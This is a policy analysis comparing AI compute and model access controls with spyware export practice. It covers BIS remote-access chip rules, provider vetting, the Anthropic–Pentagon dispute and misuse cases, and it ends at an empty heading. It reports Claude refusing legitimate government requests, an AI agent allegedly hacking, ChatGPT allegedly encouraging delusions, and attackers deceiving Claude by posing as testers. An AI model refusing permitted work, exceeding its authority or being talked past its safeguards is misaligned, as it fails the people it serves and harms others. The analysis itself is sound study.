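The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS similarly held that a company exported nothing if a foreign customer used its program on an American server but could not download it.

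A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip without a licence could legally rent the same chip in a third country. This made sense for rules about objects, since a rented chip stays where it is and only data crosses the border. But customers buy AI chips for the calculations the chips perform, and renting gives them those calculations too.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 American officials were studying how Chinese companies used the chips remotely, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice. Three months later the government changed the rule. BIS (2026) announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

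### Who needs a licence now

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, already in force while the public comments on it. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives certain customers a significant volume of computing power. Officials decide applications case by case.

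Those customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran, North Korea and Sudan, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The data centre can be anywhere abroad.

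Suppose a Dutch company, Cedar, orders chips to rent to the Amsterdam subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen. Because the parent company is Chinese, a supplier who knows of the plan needs a licence if the volume is large enough. Putting a reseller between Cedar and the subsidiary would not remove this requirement, because the rule covers indirect access. If Cedar takes on the customer after the chips arrive, Cedar itself must get the licence.

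This last duty goes further than the EU's catch-all clause, because Cedar must keep checking who its customers are for as long as it runs the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### What a data centre has to find out

Under the general American export regulations, knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning more. The EU's guidelines on surveillance exports start from "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse. Cedar would therefore be in a weaker position than a European spyware vendor if it left the ownership question off its customer form.

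BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls part of a customer, even through other companies. This is broader than the test for a licence. If a Chinese investor owns 20 percent of a French start-up, Cedar should discover the stake, but the start-up's headquarters and ultimate parent may still be French. Cedar would then have to judge whether the investor really controls the start-up.

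The remote-access rule's ultimate-parent test covers a new subsidiary of a Chinese parent from the day it opens, which closes a gap that the Entity List still has while the affiliates rule is suspended. It is less clear whether the test covers an apparently independent company in Dubai that a founder in Shenzhen personally owns.

### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. To calculate a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

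1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This rating fits the statement by IFP, an American think tank, that the H100 and H200 exceed an export-control threshold almost tenfold, since the lowest such threshold is 1,600 TPP. The same method gives these figures for other Nvidia chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
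| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster of this size is expensive but far smaller than the ones leading companies use to train their best models. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of the speed given above, 760 H100s would need more than five years to reach that threshold. The cluster could still train a smaller model, adapt an existing one or run one for many users. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them.

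The threshold applies to the combined capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system. A customer that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies might therefore stay below it. This arrangement would suit three separate jobs better than one large training run, because the chips in such a run must constantly exchange data.

### The exemption for recommender systems

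The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares many ordinary businesses, but it depends on what the system is for, which a compute provider cannot establish from a passport or a company register.

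A customer can use the same chips to rank videos and, hours later, to train a language model. Cedar could ask its customer to promise to run only a recommender system, much as surveillance vendors ask police forces to promise lawful use. To check the promise, Cedar would have to look at what the customer ran or look for signs of it in records, such as those of data passing between the chips. Customers with trade secrets will resist close inspection. Even an honest answer about purpose can become outdated, as with Tehran's traffic cameras.

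### Gaps and early effects

The rule sorts customers by nationality. A supplier needs a licence if it rents enough chips to a Chinese hospital, but not if it rents them to a European company planning large-scale fraud. The rule's stated aims are national security and foreign policy, so it has no human rights test even for the customers it covers. It therefore resembles the security bans on Hikvision cameras more than the human rights listings.

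The rule also doesn't fully close the route it was written for. Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags*, a newsletter analysis of the chip trade by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026). In a separate rule in January 2026, BIS (2026) had also ended its presumption of refusal for sales of chips like the H200 to China, subject to conditions. A Chinese company may therefore be able to apply to buy a chip that it can now rent in quantity only from a licensed data centre.

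Morrison Foerster called some of the government's statements about earlier rentals "significant but contestable". If officials treat past deals as unlawful, data centre operators will object that they relied on the bureau's published opinions. That objection seems fair for ordinary rentals before November 2026, but it would be weaker for a company that had hidden its customer or helped to smuggle chips.

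Officials also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where they see a higher risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the supplier reports on the shipments. Stan (2026) describes this as a monthly duty in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

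Companies reacted before the 90 days were up. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. They also report that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips and that banks had paused loans. Malaysia separately advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on the American blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Data centres depend on banks and suppliers more than most spyware vendors do, which gives the rule some force even where American officials cannot inspect a data centre.

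### What model providers ask of their users

No general American law requires a model provider to identify everyone who uses its service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set their own conditions and ask more of customers who want more capable or less restricted models.

All three limit where people may use their models. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access from China to its API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. Google's developer terms restrict its Gemini API to listed regions. A ban based only on location is easy to get round, because a user can disguise their location and a Chinese company can open an office in Singapore.

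Anthropic addressed the second problem in September 2025 by barring companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever they operate. The policy preceded the government's interest in parent companies by more than a year, and it goes further in one respect because it applies to customers of any size. The 50 percent threshold is easy to state, but it misses an owner who holds 49 percent and controls the company with the help of friendly partners.

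In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for businesses that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone in the organisation had to show a government identity document from a supported country, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit made it harder for a banned customer to return under new company names. But the document identifies one person and does not show who owns the business or what the business plans to do.

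The companies' usage policies restrict what customers may use their services for. OpenAI has forbidden customers to build face-recognition databases without people's consent, or to identify people in public spaces in real time for law enforcement. Anthropic also restricts surveillance, and has asked businesses that give the public legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the output and to disclose that they use AI. These rules are mostly promises by the customer, like the human rights clause in Milestone's video software licence. A provider that hosts its model is better placed to enforce them because it can examine requests and close accounts.

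In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts, probably operated from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. The users' documents described sending reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. OpenAI found the misuse itself and made it public, which no spyware vendor is known to have done with a customer. The bans did not prevent the users from switching to another company's model.

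Customers can also evade checks by lying about their purpose. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing defences. Anthropic detected the activity and closed the accounts, but some break-ins had already succeeded.

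### Vetted access to hacking and biology

Security researchers need answers that would also help attackers. If a provider refuses every request about breaking into software, the people who fix security flaws lose a useful tool. Providers have therefore started to lift some restrictions for users they have checked.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity, and businesses could request access for a whole team. OpenAI's bans on stealing data and making malicious software still applied to both. In August 2025, OpenAI had announced that it would offer less restricted versions of GPT-5 to selected customers working in biological fields such as biodefence. Google took a narrower approach in 2025, offering an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, to selected organisations and professionals for research.

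Anthropic's Project Glasswing was stricter because it restricted access to the entire model. In April 2026, the company judged that its new Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to find and fix flaws in widely used software. In June, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

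Choosing a few large organisations is safer at first, since Anthropic can know each of them and they have reputations to lose. It also gives those organisations a head start, while a volunteer who maintains an important program alone may wait for months. Identity checks can give access to more of these people, but a genuine passport is little evidence that its owner is a careful researcher. Errata Security's old objection about the small internet provider also applies here, because the honest customer with the least paperwork has the hardest time proving its case.

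These decisions also lack an obvious route of appeal. A bank that refuses a customer follows public rules, and a regulator can inspect its records. An AI company that refuses a security researcher applies its own criteria, some of which it may have good reason to hide from attackers.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's decision about who could use its models. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which officials could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

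OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The description is reasonable, because a company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's product will find it hard to treat a request as optional. But the executive order creates no licence to apply for and no published test to pass.

It is also legally unclear how far Commerce can use export controls to restrict access to hosted models. Under the bureau's older view, a foreigner who uses a program on an American server without downloading it receives no export. A Claude user abroad receives answers, while the model's files stay with Anthropic or its cloud provider. The November rule on chips changes that view only in part, so it does not settle the question.

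It is also unclear what a company must now do to avoid such an order. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy is justified for details of a model's most dangerous abilities, but it is harder to justify for the terms on which a company may sell its product, because other companies need to know those terms to comply.

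### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act treats misuse mainly as a risk of the model. The provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must test it, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. These duties are law, but they do not include a general requirement to identify customers.

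Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that the EU AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The code of practice that explains how providers can comply requires much more. It covers risks such as help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, and suggests limiting API access to vetted users as one safeguard. Providers may use other safeguards instead if those reduce the risk enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

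This flexibility suits models with different abilities, but it leaves much to the provider's judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues also warn that responsibility can become scattered when one company makes the model, a second builds an agent with it and a third deploys the agent. The model's maker may not know the final user, and the company that does may not understand what the model can do. Surveillance vendors had a similar problem with resellers.

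Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which depend on the intended use. The EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Lawsuits by American states

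American states have sued over harm that chatbot users suffer or cause. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with states on common policies.

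Most of these claims differ from those against spyware vendors, because the person who used the product is often the person it harmed. Knowing a user's name would have prevented little of the harm, although knowing the user's age might have helped. The states can also argue that OpenAI misdescribed its product, without having to show that the company should have refused a particular customer.

The allegations about violence are closer to customer misuse, since the victim may never have used ChatGPT. A court would then have to decide what the chatbot contributed to the violence, what OpenAI knew and whether it owed the victim anything. By mid-November California had also sued OpenAI over what a CyberScoop headline described as hacking by its AI agents. That case concerns the conduct of OpenAI's own systems, so the company cannot simply blame a customer.

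### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt someone. After the attack, OpenAI found that the shooter had opened a second account.

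Canadian ministers demanded an explanation. OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. It also promised a direct line to Canadian police. These changes are company policy, and OpenAI could revise them again. The family of a girl wounded in the attack sued the company in British Columbia.

The argument for a legal duty is that a company which considers someone too dangerous for its chatbot may be the only one able to warn others. Closing the account protects the company's service but does not reduce the danger to other people. One precedent is the duty of Californian therapists, since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Banks must also report suspicious transactions without waiting for proof of a crime, and American internet companies must report child sexual abuse material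 they discover.

The first objection to a broad reporting duty is the number of false reports. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false reports for every billion users. Because of some of these reports, armed police would go to the homes of novelists, or of people in distress who had described a thought they would never act on. Other users might stop confiding in a chatbot, or move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. In a repressive country, a duty to report "dangerous" users could force the provider to inform on the government's critics.

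A narrow duty to report would avoid much of this. It could apply when a trained person who has read the conversation believes the user poses a serious threat to someone's life, even if there is no date or named victim. Where the police cannot be trusted with the reports, an independent body could receive them first. The duty to report would also need to come with some duty to monitor, because a provider that did no monitoring would not find such messages. OpenAI had to decide whether to call the police only because it had detected them.

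## When a government customer refuses the vendor's limits

OpenAI could close the shooter's account without asking anyone. A vendor has much less freedom when the customer is a government that sees the vendor's limits as an intrusion on its authority. Critics of the surveillance trade have mostly complained that vendors let governments do too much, but since 2025 some cloud and AI companies have tried to hold governments to limits that those governments rejected.

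### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call alleged that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store and analyse vast numbers of intercepted calls from Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank (Capacity, *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit*, 2025). Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. It hired Covington & Burling, the law firm that had audited AnyVision for it, to investigate with help from an independent technical consultant.

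Microsoft had announced in May that a first review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but had admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. In the second review, Microsoft did not open the calls stored on Azure, although Azure runs on Microsoft's own computers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had never accessed the Israeli defence ministry's content and had examined only its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, according to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*.

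Those records included information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which Smith said supported elements of the Guardian's reporting, as quoted in Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. A cloud provider can therefore find signs of a breach in its own bills and correspondence without looking at the customer's data. But a storage bill does not show whether the customer is storing phone calls or satellite pictures, and Microsoft began this review only after journalists had told it what to look for.

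On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to one unit of the ministry, but he did not announce a break with the ministry as a whole. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, which was published seven weeks before the decision. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper.

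In November 2025 Microsoft gave employees a new internal channel to report concerns about how customers use its technology, and promised to strengthen the human rights review it does before signing some contracts. Employees are a sensible source of warnings, because some of the evidence in this case was in their emails.

### The Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon may not have been free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to Israeli government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian and its two partners reported, partly from leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their standard terms. Sources told the Guardian that Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus but refused some of Israel's demands.

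The same report described a secret signal for telling Israel that a foreign court had ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it. The company would pay Israel a sum based on the foreign country's dialling code. Italy's code is 39, so a payment of 3,900 shekels would mean Italy had obtained the data. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry denied making companies break the law.

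Google has long maintained that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to Nimbus. That could be true even if the Guardian is right, because the policy might forbid a use that the contract prevents Google from stopping. Outsiders cannot check this because the full contract is not public.

Israel has a good reason to want such a term. A state that moves its records to a foreign company's computers has to worry that shareholders, staff or a foreign court will force the company to cut it off. That is a strong argument for protecting hospitals and tax offices but a weaker one for protecting an intelligence unit, and a contract could treat the two differently.

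### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is much better documented because both sides had to file papers in court. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how the dispute began.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for defence work were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. The defence department nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement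 worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

The two limits were only promises by the customer. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. If the department had broken either promise, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press.

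Other restrictions are part of the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". In one case, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Spyware customers do not face this problem, because Pegasus does not refuse operations on their merits.

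### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger and as essential to national security.

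Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting off access within days, though the military gave itself up to six months to find a replacement.

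Talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
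| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In March, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. In August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that officials should have heard from the company before acting. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting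 of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so the outcome depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch. The majority responded that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority fairly described how the military would depend on Anthropic over several years, but the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, so they have a chance to find a restriction before an operation depends on it.

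Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and subversion, not a restriction that a supplier states openly in its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision could let the government use a law against foreign spying to coerce contractors.

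The different wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law before her. But the wording does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the department acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term. The ultimatum supports this, since Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing, without withdrawing anything it had said. Lin relied on the insults in the public announcements and on a memo by Michael that counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The refusal is enough to explain why the department would end the contract, but it is a poor explanation for forbidding a company that makes boots for the army to use Claude in its accounts department.

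More rulings are likely to follow these two. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In early September Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

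### What OpenAI and others accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had by then reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI published parts of its contract. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or the department's own policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI announced an added term barring intentional use of its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved.

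In a leaked memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in this deal "safety theater". He is a competitor who had just lost the customer, but his criticism is fair for the weapons clause, which depends on a policy the department can rewrite. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same whatever the policy was. But if OpenAI really controlled its filters, they could stop a forbidden use, which Anthropic's contract could not. Their value depends on whether OpenAI may refuse a request that the department considers lawful, and this is not clear from the published extracts.

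### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, whereas nobody elected Amodei. Armed forces also have to know that their equipment will work. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

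Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough to decide whom to kill. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. Anthropic also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. An agency may lawfully hold millions of separate records about people's movements, purchases and contacts, which once revealed little because no one had time to read them all. A model can combine them into a profile of every person, and a contract clause allowing any lawful use would permit this if existing law does.

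It is up to Congress whether to change that law, but a company can still decline to take part in the meantime. Anthropic's limits also avoided most of the old objection to vendors supervising the police, because they ruled out two kinds of use and did not require the company to approve individual targets. The telephone call for exceptions came closest to a veto, and Anthropic would have done better to leave it out.

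The "any lawful use" clause also does the opposite of what the better spyware contracts were meant to do. NSO's 2021 terms put the contract's definitions of crime and terrorism above the customer's domestic law. Under the American clause, the customer's law is the only limit, and in secret work the customer's lawyers will usually be the first to interpret it.

In principle, both sides can get what they want if the government buys elsewhere. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court cases were about what else a government may do to a company that refuses its demands. Henderson warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same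 designation.

### The leverage on each side

Competition weakened both vendors' refusals. Unit 8200 could apparently turn to another cloud provider, and the Defense Department could turn to OpenAI. But replacing a model is harder than moving stored files, and a vendor with a better product than its rivals can refuse more often without losing customers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the department kept using it during the phase-out. By April 2026 officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

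Secrecy mostly favours the customer. Anthropic could not see classified work, and nobody outside Nimbus can read the whole contract. Publicity helped Microsoft's critics by forcing the company to investigate. It also had a downside for Anthropic, since the department treated Anthropic's public statements as evidence of hostility.

The American government had far more power over Anthropic than Israel had over Microsoft. Israel could stop buying from Microsoft, but it could not order Microsoft's other customers to leave. Washington tried to make its contractors stop using Anthropic, and Anthropic told the courts that it stood to lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. When the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation in April, it called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's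 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic wins, it will have spent most of a year under the designation.

Washington can use its purchasing power to encourage or discourage vendors' limits on customers. The executive order that held up Paragon's contract with immigration enforcement directed agencies to avoid vendors whose foreign customers misused spyware. Hegseth's memorandum directed the military to avoid AI vendors that restricted its lawful use of their products. A company could comply with both by policing its foreign customers and allowing the US military any lawful use.

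## How far the comparison with AI providers holds

The Defense Department could punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. Few other customers of an AI provider have that power, and the provider can refuse most of them or close their accounts at will. The provider therefore has more leverage over its customers than a spyware vendor, whose customers are all governments, but it also has far more customers to monitor.

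### Dozens of customers or millions

NSO had 60 customers in 2021, few enough for its executives to discuss each sale. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year. These were only some of its bans, but there were nearly 14 times as many of them as NSO had customers.

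An AI provider cannot commission a local lawyer's opinion on every user. It has to admit most people after a light check, monitor them automatically, and research more closely only those who want riskier capabilities. Having many users also helps, because a provider that has caught hundreds of attackers can learn what their requests look like, whereas NSO opened only 12 inquiries and preliminary reviews in 2020.

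Few companies rent enough chips to train a leading model, so a compute provider can know those customers about as well as NSO knew the ministries it sold to. A developer that limits a model to a short list of organisations can know its customers about as well.

### What the provider can see

Spyware vendors could say, sometimes truthfully, that the customer kept the records. The provider of a hosted model can examine requests unless it has agreed not to. However, the Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that developers see what attackers ask a model to do but have little information about whether a break-in followed. Security companies that watch networks and devices see the break-in but usually cannot tell whether AI helped.

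The Paris Peace Forum reports that attackers are moving to open-weight models, which their developers cannot monitor. An open-weight model resembles the Cellebrite tool that kept working in Russia, but it is harder to control because anyone can copy it and it never needs a new licence.

OpenAI has tied customers' access to whether it can see how they use its models. In April 2026 it offered a less restricted security model and warned that customers whose data it does not retain might face extra limits, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. Paragon, by contrast, sold its spyware to agencies and left the logs with them. A security firm has good reason to want its data deleted, since the requests it sends describe its clients' weaknesses. But a provider that agrees to delete the data gives up its best means of detecting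 misuse.

Providers do act on the misuse they see. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including surveillance, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in every case and that only one case involved its strongest classes of model. The low count may mean that the extra safeguards on those models work, but the models were available for only part of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it noticed.

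### Knowing who the customer is

Spyware vendors usually knew exactly who their customers were. *Cyber Mercenaries* presents NSO's account of its checks on government clients alongside dozens of documented Pegasus cases, in countries including Jordan, El Salvador and the Dominican Republic. Stricter identity checks on customers would not have prevented these abuses.

Knowing who a customer is helps an AI provider more than it helps a spyware vendor. Many of the AI provider's users would otherwise be anonymous, and a banned user could return under another name. Attaching a real name to an account may also deter some people, because police can arrest a private customer, whereas they seldom arrest officers of an intelligence service that licensed Pegasus.

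A provider that knows who a customer is still may not know what the customer plans to do. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for the programme formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, says the checks on identity and professional purpose are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Since September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes an account harder to steal but does not stop its owner from misusing it.

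### Resellers, subsidiaries and cloud platforms

Writers have drawn the comparison most directly when discussing intermediaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes spyware vendors that opened subsidiaries abroad to escape export controls, and argues that AI customers follow the same pattern. It cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but the sales were legal.

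The article recommends that AI resellers and business customers disclose their suppliers and owners, and that officials track people who move from a restricted company to a new one. Both measures address disguised ownership well. But the misuse it discusses is mainly distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers), which directly harms the provider. Ownership rules would have done little to protect the people governments attacked with Pegasus, because NSO already knew who its customers were.

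AI also has an illicit resale market. The Paris Peace Forum reports that brokers open large numbers of accounts under false details and sell anonymous access to them. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. The provider therefore has to find the links between accounts as well as inspect each one.

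Spyware resellers often worked with the vendor's knowledge, and QuaDream set up its own. Brokers who resell AI accounts, by contrast, deceive the provider, whose terms usually forbid resale, as OpenAI's do. But the provider can read the brokers' traffic even when it does not know who is behind it.

Cloud platforms are legitimate intermediaries. A customer can reach OpenAI's restricted security models through Amazon's platform, under a separate agreement. Each company may then hold part of the evidence, so the two need to agree in advance who investigates a complaint.

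### How quickly a provider can stop a customer

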